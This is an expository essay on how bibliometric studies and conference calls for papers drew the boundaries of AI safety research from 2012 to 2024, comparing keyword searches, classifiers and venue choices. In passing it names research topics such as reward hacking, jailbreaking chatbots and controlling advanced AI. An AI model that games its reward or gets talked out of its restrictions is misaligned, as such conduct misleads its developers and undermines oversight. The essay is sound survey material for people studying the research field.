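# Mapping how the boundaries of AI safety research shifted, 2012 to 2024

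## What a map of a research field shows

AI safety is research on preventing unintended or harmful behaviour of AI systems. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms of AI. Its researchers publish largely at two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). The two fields overlap, and neither has an agreed scope. Between roughly 2012 and 2024, some topics joined AI safety, some left it, and others continued throughout under their own names.

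When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, set out to count AI safety papers, it found that the field had no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories, and no widely accepted standard for what to include (*How we define AI safety tools*). In an older discipline, a journal or library heading would settle most questions about what belongs, but anyone who wants to know what AI safety research contained in a given year has to work it out from the papers.

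Six concerns recur in disputes over where AI safety ends. Adversarial robustness research aims to keep a model working when someone deliberately alters its input, such as with small stickers that make a vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit. Interpretability research aims to make the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained model understandable to people. Learning from human feedback trains a system on people's judgements or demonstrations so that it infers a goal nobody has managed to write as a formula. Fairness research studies whether a system's errors and decisions harm some groups of people more than others. Security research deals with attackers who poison training data, steal models or turn AI systems against their users. Research on loss of control considers highly capable systems whose behaviour people can no longer correct, with human extinction as the worst outcome.

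Most of these have another possible home. Robustness can sit in computer security, and learning from feedback in robotics.

### From papers to a map

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications. A bibliometric map shows papers, words or authors as points, with closely linked points near each other. Making one requires deciding which papers to include, what counts as a link, how to group the points, and how to compare different years.

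The corpus is the set of papers a study selects. The simplest way to build one is to search a database. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched the Scopus index for "AI safety" or "safe AI" and analysed 608 records, but such a search misses robustness papers that contain neither phrase. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) addressed this problem by using a separate query for each of eleven topics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) took every paper from ten chosen conferences and used a language model to sort them, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, did the same for three. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* and ETO's *AI safety*, a later edition of the same data, used a purpose-built classifier to pick articles from a database of hundreds of millions.

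Researchers can also choose papers by where their authors work. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers five companies and six universities. *What holds AI safety together*, another LessWrong post, uses one of the smaller corpora, 200 papers that social-science doctoral students chose by hand, working outwards from landmark papers and expert reading lists.

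The simplest way to link two terms on a map is keyword co-occurrence, which counts the papers in which both appear. Because rare terms clutter a map, this method needs a minimum number of occurrences. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) kept terms that occurred at least ten times in its 383 papers, while Azmi and colleagues set the minimum at five. A new term with four occurrences would be left off both maps, however much it matters to the people who coined it, so these maps can miss the start of a new topic.

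Citations link papers in several ways. One paper can cite another directly. Two papers are co-cited when a third cites both, and they are coupled when both cite the same earlier work. *Mapping the research landscape of artificial intelligence for knowledge discovery* uses co-citation to find a field's intellectual foundations and coupling to find its current fronts. Coupling suits current work because a paper's reference list is complete on the day it appears, whereas co-citations accumulate only after other people have read the paper. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used clusters based on citations across all of science, and *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) draws a citation network for a single conference.

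A co-authorship map links people who have written a paper together, or papers that share an author. Large teams distort it, because a paper with 60 authors creates 1,770 pairs. To correct for this, *What holds AI safety together* gives each pair on a paper with *n* authors a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1). Each pair on a two-author paper gets a link of strength 1, and each pair on a ten-author paper gets a link of strength 1/3.

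Finally, a computer can compare the wording of papers. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) did this for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, they used a language model to convert titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists.

A clustering algorithm then forms groups whose members have stronger links to each other than to everything else. The analyst partly decides how many groups it finds. Kirchner and colleagues chose five and acknowledged that the number was partly subjective. The silhouette score is one way to check the result. For each item, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the nearest other cluster; the score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means a sharply bounded cluster,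 and a score near 0 means an item on the border. *Artificial Intelligence in Concrete Materials* (2022), a map of research in civil engineering, treats clusters that score above 0.7 as having clear edges. That threshold is a convention, and a real field can score lower.

Comparing years is the hardest step. Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022), in *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, divided 257,000 AI papers into periods, found the clusters in each period and matched similar clusters across periods. For each cluster, they also computed density, the strength of the links inside it, and centrality, the strength of its links to other clusters. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) instead compares the whole network for 2013–2016 with the one for 2019–2020, measuring how many steps separate one topic from another.

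A map of a research field can change even when the field has not. In August 2021, for example, a major update to Toner and Acharya's source data regrouped the papers. The clusters they had analysed no longer existed in their earlier form, so they had to supply the closest match for each.

### Boundaries, merges and splits

On a map of this kind a boundary is a place where links thin out. Its strength is measurable. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group:

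homophily = links within groups ÷ all links

Homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same side, is evidence of a boundary only if it is higher than random pairing would produce, which depends on the size of the groups. Suppose a network of safety and ethics authors has 100 links, of which 80 join two people from the same side, so homophily is 0.8. If each side has half the authors, random pairing would keep about half the links inside a group, so 0.8 is far above chance. If one side has 90 percent of the authors, random pairing would give 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the same 80 links are no evidence of a boundary.

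The proper comparison is with a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what chance would produce. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used two. One kept the network's links and shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among its members. The other rewired the links at random but kept each member's number of links, to guard against mistaking the effect of a few very prolific people for a boundary. The study ran each model a thousand times. A boundary counts as established when the real network is more divided than nearly all the random ones.

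Two concerns have merged if they fall in separate clusters in an earlier period and in the same cluster in a later one, provided both periods are mapped with the same rule for choosing papers, the same type of link and the same settings. A split is the reverse. Where the groups are fixed in advance, as with safety and ethics authors, a merge appears as homophily falling towards the level expected by chance, and a split as homophily rising away from that level. In calls for papers, where conferences and workshops list the topics they invite, two concerns merge when organisers put them in one call or under one heading, and split when organisers give them separate calls or headings.

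Identical settings matter. If an analyst always asks for five clusters, a fast-growing topic can take up two of them, and two small topics may then share a cluster even though they are no closer than before.

Several of the largest studies sort papers into categories and count them by year, without measuring any links between them. These counts can show that safety's share of a conference has risen, but not that two concerns have merged, because the researchers set the boundary between those concerns when they defined the categories.

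### Labels, problems and people

Three things can move independently: the label authors use, the problems they study and the people they work with.

A label can come to cover more research without the research itself changing. In April 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the definition of AI safety had recently expanded beyond existential risks to include matters such as bias, which annoyed some in the field and pleased others. Researchers studying bias didn't have to change their methods or find new colleagues for their work to be included.

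Researchers can also work on the same problem under different labels. Roytburg and Miller pair the ethics researchers' "transparency" with the safety researchers' "interpretability", since both address the opacity of models. They similarly pair "accountability" with "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers can also use the same technique for different purposes. Toner and Acharya examined work on learning from people, and much of it seemed to them to aim at making robots more responsive to individual users, with no safety motive.

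In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) draw a related distinction between communities, worldviews and problems. They measure only the problems because, in their view, studying communities and worldviews requires anthropological and sociological fieldwork. That seems right for worldviews, but co-authorship does show part of a community. It misses people who argue, share funders and attend the same meetings without writing a paper together.

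Each kind of evidence is therefore better suited to tracking labels, problems or people. Calls for papers and authors' keywords mostly record labels. Citations and textual similarity come closer to recording problems, but both are somewhat noisy. An author may cite a paper to attack it, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar wording does not imply a similar method or research agenda. Co-authorship records which people work together. Two maps of the same years can disagree and both be correct, for example if the problems have converged while the teams have not.

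### Landmarks from 2012 to 2024

Six events serve as reference dates.

- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea of an AI vastly smarter than humans, and the dangers of one, to a wide audience.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, released an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". An article setting out the research priorities, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, appeared in *AI Magazine* that December.
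- June 2016: Dario Amodei and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by AI researchers for AI researchers. It named five technical problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.
- 2018: FAccT, then called FAT*, and AIES held their first meetings.
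- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- November 2023: The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

Publication lags behind events by months. Researchers had already written the 2022 conference papers when ChatGPT came out, so any effect on proceedings should appear from 2023 onwards. Even then, a rise after an event is weak evidence that the event caused it.

### Which years the studies cover

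Coverage is thinnest for the earliest years. Of the studies below that measure links, only a handful reach back before 2018, and they use such different corpora and types of link that their results cannot be combined into one series. The studies that connect safety papers with papers from the ethics conferences start in 2018 at the earliest, the year the conferences began, so none covers 2012 to 2017. Even a map that spans many years consists mainly of recent papers, because the literature has grown. The table lists the studies roughly by starting date, earliest first.

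| Study | Years covered | Corpus | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | 1985–2019 | Database results for eleven topics | None (yearly counts) |
| Azmi and colleagues | 1995–June 2025 | 608 Scopus records | Shared keywords; co-authorship |
| Toner and Acharya | Roughly 2010–2020 | 15,197 papers in eight clusters | Citations |
| Kirchner and colleagues | 2012–2022 | Posts on the Alignment Forum, a research forum, and arXiv preprints | Similarity of text |
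| *What holds AI safety together* | 2015–2025 | 200 hand-picked papers | Co-authorship |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | Up to November 2023 | 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers | Shared terms |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | Ethics: 2018–July 2025; safety: up to July 2025 | 3,555 papers, half from FAccT and AIES | Shared terms; similarity of text |
| *Four Years of FAccT* | 2018–2021 | FAccT papers | Citations |
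| ETO, earlier edition | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 articles with English titles and abstracts | None (counts) |
| ETO, later edition | 2019–2024 | English-language articles | None (counts) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three machine-learning conferences | None (classification) |
| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve venues | Co-authorship |
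| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | None (classification) |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 papers from five companies and six universities | None (classification) |
| Delaney and Guest | January 2022–July 2024 | 80 papers from three companies | None (classification) |

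## How the choice of papers sets the boundary

Each of these studies began with a decision about which papers count as AI safety. Some researchers wrote a definition and applied it. Others used a list of search terms, an instruction to a language model or a choice of conferences, which also defines the field, even if only implicitly. The resulting map omits any concern the rule excludes, however many links it has to the rest of the field, and shows any concern the rule includes as part of AI safety, even if the people who work on it never use the term.

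### Two definitions from one research centre

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre that runs ETO, has defined AI safety twice, and the two definitions differ on fairness.

In their 2022 brief for CSET, Toner and Acharya treated AI safety as mainly technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended AI behaviour, and set aside legal, political and social research. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, their name for learning goals from people. They derived these categories from a 2018 article by DeepMind's safety researchers and from the example topics of a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The brief's outline of the field therefore came from one company and one funder, though Toner and Acharya did not present the categories as complete.

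ETO wrote the second definition in 2023 for its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research trends. The definition covers research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, undesired bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems, as well as work that builds a specific, defined idea of fairness into a system.

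Research on bias falls within ETO's definition of AI safety because of the word "intended". Developers seldom write down what they intend, so ETO assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that they do not intend a system to do what a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, it assumes that car makers do not intend their autonomous cars to kill people, and that the designers of a credit-scoring algorithm do not intend it to discriminate illegally by race. Racial discrimination by the algorithm therefore counts as a malfunction, and research on preventing it counts as safety research.

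The same definition excludes much that other people would include. An article on methods for making a system follow utilitarian values probably qualifies, but one arguing that utilitarian ethics is the best moral theory for AI developers to adopt probably does not. Most policy research doesn't qualify either, because it deals with developers' incentives and not directly with how to build or deploy a safe system, although some practical governance measures do. The definition also excludes research agendas and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. On a strict reading, excluding research agendas would rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that gave the field much of its technical programme. Toner and Acharya's search also left that paper outside their eight main clusters.

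The two CSET definitions differ less in their wording than in which papers they include. Discrimination that a developer did not intend is unintended behaviour, so a paper on a biased credit model could also fit the general definition in the 2022 brief. The brief's choice of three areas and their 25 search terms excluded such papers. The terms include "adversarial example", "human feedback" and any word beginning "interpretab", but nothing about bias or fairness.

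Between the 2022 brief and the 2023 Almanac, CSET added fairness to its working definition of AI safety. This changed only the label, though a reader comparing the two might conclude that fairness had joined the field. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* groups much the same concerns under "trustworthy AI", a label it applies to 18 clusters whose topics include adversarial attacks, explainable AI, algorithmic fairness and differential privacy, a technique for protecting individuals' data.

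### Keyword lists

Applying a definition of AI safety research to thousands of papers requires a procedure, and a common one is keyword search. Two measures describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of selected papers that belong in the set. Recall is the share of papers belonging in the set that the search finds.

Juric and colleagues divided AI safety into technical safety, ethics and policy. They sampled the results of each topic query and adjusted its wording until about 90 percent were on topic. This figure measures precision, and they had no comparable figure for recall. They tuned the queries on Scopus, then also ran them on Web of Science and Google Scholar. They dropped some topics, such as verifiability, because no query gave clean results.

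Their main finding is that AI safety research has grown significantly since 2015, with interpretability and explainability contributing the most. AI ethics research had grown steadily since 2003 and faster since 2010, while there was very little AI policy research before 2018. Fairness research grew only slightly, partly because the query required the word "ethics" alongside "bias", "fairness" or "discrimination" and so missed technical papers on fairness that never mention ethics.

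The interpretability query accepted any record that contained "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability", whatever the paper's purpose. The largest sources of technical papers were the journals *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, and common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems. Much of the growth since 2015 therefore probably came from people who wanted more transparent models for practical uses and would not have called their work safety research.

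Keyword lists can also put a concern on a different side of the boundary between safety and ethics than other studies do. Juric and colleagues searched for "existential risk" and "superintelligence" under AI ethics. *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* (2018) searched the titles of papers at leading AI venues for ethics terms, which included "racism" and "unemployment" but also "security", "privacy" and "fooling". Researchers often describe an adversarial example as fooling a model, so a paper on fooling an image classifier counted as ethics in 2018. Four years later, Toner and Acharya counted the same kind of work as robustness, one of their three areas of safety.

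Some concerns have names that are too ordinary to search for. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" off their list because the phrase occurs all over machine learning, even though DeepMind's researchers had named it as a robustness problem. "Adversarial example" is much more distinctive. Concerns with unusual names are therefore easier to map than those with common names, regardless of how central they are to safety.

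Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields and tested them on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety list matched about 91 percent of the safety papers, and the ethics list matched 80 percent of the ethics papers. But the false positive rate, the share of papers that do not belong but match anyway, was 41.3 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. Part of the reason is that the safety list includes "testing" and "validation", words that appear in all kinds of machine-learning papers.

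Lists also become outdated. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) complain in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, a CSET comparison of selection methods, that keyword queries take a long time to develop and maintain and risk "going stale". Toner and Acharya's list has no entry for jailbreaking (talking a chatbot out of its restrictions) or red teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), while Roytburg and Miller's 2025 list has both.

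### Classifiers trained on experts' labels

Researchers can label some papers by hand and train a program to imitate their judgement, instead of guessing which words mark a safety paper. The Almanac works this way, and ETO's *Documentation* for its database describes the procedure.

CSET staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and used a written definition to mark each as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles again using the same definition, and the two readers agreed 75 percent of the time.

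ETO then added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and divided the whole collection into a development set (15 percent), a validation set (15 percent) and a training set (70 percent). It used the development set to build 83 labelling functions, which are crude rules that vote on whether an article concerns safety. Sixty-nine of them looked for particular words, text patterns, venues or publication years, and the other 14 used groups of similarly worded articles. ETO selected functions whose votes matched the human labels at least 74 percent of the time. Articles received about five votes on average. ETO combined the votes into a provisional label for every article in the training set, then trained its final classifier on those labels.

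On the validation set, the classifier reached a precision of 73.1 percent and a recall of 79.8 percent. At those rates, if there were 100 true safety articles, it would find about 80 and add about 29 that do not belong, for a total of 109. That total is only 9 percent too high, but more than a quarter of the articles counted are wrong, so any finer analysis of them is much less reliable than the total. These error rates may not hold for the literature as a whole, since ETO drew some of its labelled articles from conferences and workshops with a known interest in safety, where safety articles are much more common.

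A separate model must also class an article as AI research before the classifier can count it as AI safety. A public CSET dataset likewise has safety predictions only for works already classed as AI, computer vision, robotics or language processing. This first step may exclude an essay on AI risk in a philosophy or law journal before the definition of safety is applied.

A trained classifier can fill a gap in a hand-made list of papers. Kirchner and colleagues found that the number of alignment preprints dropped sharply after 2019 while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing. They suspected that the drop came from their own collection, which extended a list someone else had compiled in 2020. They trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 alignment preprints from 1,679 papers that those preprints cited. Given one paper of each kind, it ranked the alignment paper higher about 75 percent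 of the time. They ran it on the AI section of the preprint server arXiv and added the 4,621 papers that scored above a threshold. With those papers included, the number of preprints rose as fast as the number of forum posts.

The decline had been an artefact of the list. The classifier corrected this, but its examples of alignment research were the original 707 papers, and its counterexamples were papers that their authors cited but the compilers had left out. It therefore applies the compilers' boundary to new papers without testing whether that boundary is sensible.

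### Language models as classifiers

Since about 2024 researchers have increasingly skipped the training stage and put the definition into a prompt. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the 2026 conference tracker on LessWrong, had the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read the title and abstract of each of its 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model put each paper in one of four classes:

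- AI safety, meaning frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

This is a much narrower idea of safety than ETO's. Fairness has its own class, and so does explainable AI, which Juric and colleagues had counted as part of the largest source of growth in AI safety. Because every paper goes into exactly one class, a paper about both fairness and alignment is counted under only one of them.

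Its compilers revised the prompt until the results matched their own criteria, and they call the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy". They also publish the full rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, so a critic can look up a decision and dispute it. This is much harder to do with the votes of 83 labelling functions.

Roytburg and Miller used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove false positives from their keyword search. They instructed it to accept a paper only if its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. The prompt's example of safety was a method for making language models produce less harmful content, and its example of ethics was a study of gender bias in hiring algorithms. Protection against traditional cybersecurity threats did not count. On a sample of 120 decisions, the two human annotators agreed with each other 111 times,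 and the model's decisions matched one annotator's 109 times and the other's 113 times. The filter reduced the set from 11,831 papers to 6,442.

Roytburg and Miller used the model only to choose which papers to keep. To sort these into safety and ethics, they went back to the keywords and divided the number of safety matches by the number of all matches. A score of 1 meant a paper was purely safety, 0 meant purely ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. Their 609 mixed papers therefore have mixed vocabulary, which suggests but does not establish that they cover both subjects.

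Prompting a model takes less labour than training a classifier. When Aiken and colleagues used prompting to identify papers on the development of large language models, they reached 88 percent precision and full recall with far fewer hand-labelled papers. But experts largely agree on what counts as developing a language model, and they disagree about what counts as AI safety. On a disputed topic, a model that follows its prompt faithfully will consistently reproduce one side of the disagreement.

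### Lists of venues and organisations

All the methods so far start from a pool of papers, and the choice of pool excludes more papers than any later step. The conference tracker leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its compilers say make up a large part of safety research. They advise reading the results as a record of how safety enters mainstream AI research. Kirchner and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice, with 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints. Unpublished work is in neither pool, and Juric and colleagues point out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, had decided not to publish most of its research.

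Adding or removing a specialist conference can change the balance between fields. Roytburg and Miller kept 814 of the 890 papers from FAccT and 535 of the 583 from AIES, but only 406 of the 7,979 from ICML. FAccT and AIES, the two ethics conferences, made up under 2 percent of the papers Roytburg and Miller started with but about a fifth of those they kept. The LessWrong tracker covers three conferences, and neither FAccT nor AIES is among them.

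Venues also affect what a category contains. Silva and Oduro found that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy. Ethics papers at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability, subjects that machine-learning conferences rarely cover. Someone who studied "AI ethics" at NeurIPS alone would find a technical field with a strong interest in privacy, and might reasonably conclude that it was fairly close to AI safety.

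Selecting papers by organisation has similar effects. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* began with 9,439 generative AI papers from its chosen companies and universities, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to help pick out the 1,178 (about 12 percent) on safety and reliability. It calls these papers "AI governance research", which it defines as technical and applied research on safety and reliability. ETO would call the same work AI safety, and its definition of that term mostly excludes policy work.

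### Less than 1 percent, 2 percent or 8 percent

These choices explain why published estimates of the field's size differ so much. The conference tracker gives the following shares.

| Year | Share on AI safety | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
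| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

Toner and Acharya put safety at less than 1 percent of AI research. They divided the 15,197 papers in their eight clusters by the 1.9 million papers in all clusters that consist mostly of AI research, which gives 0.8 percent. The Almanac's figure is 2 percent. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, compared with about 1.2 million AI articles in ETO's *The state of global AI research*. A year later, ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023 and again put the share at about 2 percent, because AI research as a whole had also grown.

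The figures of under 1 percent, 2 percent and 8 percent cannot be read as a rise in safety's share of AI research, because they are shares of different populations. The first covers AI-heavy citation clusters, the second English-language AI articles from anywhere in the world, and the third papers accepted at three selective conferences. The methods of counting safety research also differ. Toner and Acharya counted whole clusters, which included papers unrelated to safety and missed safety papers scattered through other clusters. ETO and the tracker both counted individual papers, but only ETO's definition of safety includes bias.

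The choice of papers affects the measured share of safety research even when the years are similar. From 2019 to 2023 the tracker found 215 safety papers among 22,661, or 0.9 percent, while ETO's share for 2018 to 2023 was about twice that. The tracker's later figures are higher mainly because they cover later years.

Changes within one series are better evidence, because the same rule applies to every year. The tracker's share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and no plausible change to the boundary would erase that increase. The earliest figures are less reliable, because there are only nine papers for 2019 and a rubric written in 2026 may exclude safety work from before the current vocabulary existed.

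Even a single series can change over time. ETO's *Research Almanac* now covers 2019 to 2024 and gives 11 August 2026 as its latest update. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an author at an American organisation (21 percent of the total) and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one (12 percent). Both percentages imply a total of about 56,000 articles.

The American share was 40 percent and then 30 percent in the two earlier editions, and 21 percent in the latest. At least part of the latest fall must come from ETO's changes to its data sources and its method of matching authors to organisations. Each edition shares five of its six years with the one before. The latest replaced 2018 with 2024, when American output was 66 percent above its 2019 level, so the number of American articles should have risen. Instead, it fell from roughly 13,500 to 11,829.

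The same page suggests how broad ETO's definition is in practice. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is among the ten companies with the most AI safety articles, with 93, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Topics can also overlap on the site. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that adversarial machine learning now has its own page, although research on adversarial inputs still falls within the definition of AI safety.

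### A credit-scoring paper under eight rules

An invented paper, "Reducing racial bias in a credit-scoring model", finds that among applicants who would have repaid their loans, a lender's model turns down Black applicants more often than similar white applicants. Adding a fairness constraint to the model's training shrinks the gap but slightly reduces accuracy. NeurIPS accepts the paper, whose abstract contains the words "AI", "racial bias" and "fairness", but neither "safety" nor "ethics".

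| Study | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Fairness is not one of the three areas, and no search term matches | Neither |
| ETO | Undesired bias and implemented fairness are part of the definition | Safety |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Ethics and fairness form a separate class | Ethics |
| Roytburg and Miller | "Racial bias" is an ethics keyword, and the prompt accepts a similar paper on hiring | Ethics |
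| Silva and Oduro | Fairness is a branch of ethics | Ethics |
| Juric and colleagues | Fairness belongs to technical safety, but the query requires the word "ethics" | Safety if "ethics" appears anywhere in the database record, otherwise neither |
| *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research* | The title contains none of the ethics terms; "racism" and "racist" are listed, "racial" is not | Neither |
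| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | A credit-scoring model is not generative AI | Neither |

Small changes to a paper on fairness in lending can change how it is classified. If the abstract mentions checking the results on a validation set, Roytburg and Miller's formula finds one safety keyword and one ethics keyword and classifies the paper as mixed. If the word "ethics" appears in the record, Juric and colleagues' query includes it as a paper on AI safety. If the paper is submitted to FAccT instead of NeurIPS, the LessWrong tracker omits it. If an argument about which idea of fairness a lender should adopt replaces the experiment, ETO no longer counts the paper as safety research, because the argument is normative.

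## What calls for papers and workshops grouped together

Months before a meeting, conference organisers publish a call for papers listing the topics they want, and authors use it to judge whether their work belongs there. Each call is therefore evidence of which concerns one group of organisers put together at the time. Organisers write calls to fill a programme, whereas researchers later create keyword lists and classifiers to measure the field. Calls also go back to 2012, further than any study that connects safety papers with the ethics conferences.

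### From superintelligence to reliable machine learning, 2012–2017

In December 2012 the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Nick Bostrom directed, held the first conference on the impacts and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. ISPR's *Call* (2012) is the International Society for Presence Research's copy of the announcement. In it, the organisers asked how to predict the effects of superintelligent machines, how to ensure "both safety and predictability of advanced AI systems", and whether a rigorous study of "AGI control methods" could lead to usable security protocols. They hoped to combine computer science, mathematics and philosophy, and described the subject as a "non-experimental academic field". The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute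 (MIRI), offered $1,000 for the best paper on AGI safety.

In this call, safety meant controlling machines that nobody had built. None of the questions concerned bias, privacy or any system then in use. The papers appeared in a special volume of a specialist AI journal, introduced by the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, rather than at a machine-learning conference.

The workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, held at ICML in June 2016, addressed machine-learning researchers in their own terms. *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016) named three aspects of reliability: robustness to novel or adversarial inputs, adaptation to changed conditions, and monitoring by people who can step in when something goes wrong. Its examples were autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants. The call does not use the word "safety", although two of the six organisers worked at MIRI and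 the stated aim of "robust and beneficial" AI repeated the language of the 2015 open letter.

Jacob Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out the same month. For the workshop's second edition that December, at NIPS (the earlier name of NeurIPS), Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP*, expanded the three aspects to five. He added awareness, a system's ability to detect that it can no longer make reliable predictions, and value learning, which covered how to learn what people want from a system and how the system should act while it is still uncertain about that. The call thus grouped robustness with alignment at a leading machine-learning conference. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the announcement for 2017, left value learning out of its main aspects, which were robustness, awareness and adaptation.

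The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University co-sponsored the December 2016 workshop. On CSER's website, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes the workshop's 29 papers as "AI safety" and says that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field". The same papers thus appeared under "reliability" for the researchers who attended and under "AI safety" for CSER's readers. A search of workshop titles for "safety" would miss them.

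### Two ethics conferences with different scopes

FAT* (now FAccT) and AIES held their first meetings three weeks apart in February 2018. Bibliometric studies usually group their papers together to represent AI ethics, but the two conferences' first calls for papers were quite different.

The chairs of FAT* grouped their topics under the three words of the conference's name. Fairness covered techniques for measuring and reducing bias. Accountability included the privacy of user data, and transparency included the interpretability of machine-learning models. The topics did not include safety, alignment or the control of advanced systems. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT, after the 2020 meeting, according to a historical note above its *Press Release* (2018).

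ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced AIES in September 2017 as a joint project of the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The first call, AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed twelve topics, including "Value alignment", "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" as well as fairness, law and the effects of AI on work. AIES therefore invited work on the main concerns of the 2012 Oxford conference from the start. A study that counts every AIES paper as ethics will count some alignment and control work as ethics too. An AAAI spring symposium from that year was similarly broad. Its organisers asked for work on the "ethics, safety and trustworthiness of AI" and welcomed both short-term and long-term analysis.

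Later AIES calls kept safety but grouped it with different topics. In AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2019, "Value alignment" became "Value alignment and AI safety", and "Controlling AI" became "Meaningful human control of AI". AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2022 lists safety and value alignment separately, under "Meaningful control, safety, and security of AI" and "Value alignment and moral decision making". The call from AIES (2024) also grouped safety with governance and regulation, and AIES's *Call for Papers* for 2025 kept that wording. The organisers of the 2026 conference sorted the topics under headings. In a copy of the call from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, safety is under "Power, Governance, and Political Economy" and value alignment is under "AI Systems, Values, and Ethical Design".

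AIES organisers first associated safety with giving machines the right values, and later with security and government. In a call for papers, this change counts as a split, but it does not mean they lost interest in either safety or machine values.

### Workshops with "safety" in the title

AIES met in Honolulu in January 2019 alongside that year's AAAI conference, which hosted a workshop called SafeAI on the first day of AIES. AIES and SafeAI both had a submission deadline of 5 November 2018, so someone with a paper on human control of AI could have sent it to either.

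The organisers of SafeAI came from a French technology institute, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and three European universities. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had helped to organise the 2012 Oxford conference. The workshop's 18 topics combined safety engineering, long used for aircraft and industrial plants, with newer research on alignment. The safety engineering topics included verification, certification and liability. The alignment topics included AGI safety, corrigibility (the design of systems that people can correct) and four of the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, all but safe exploration.

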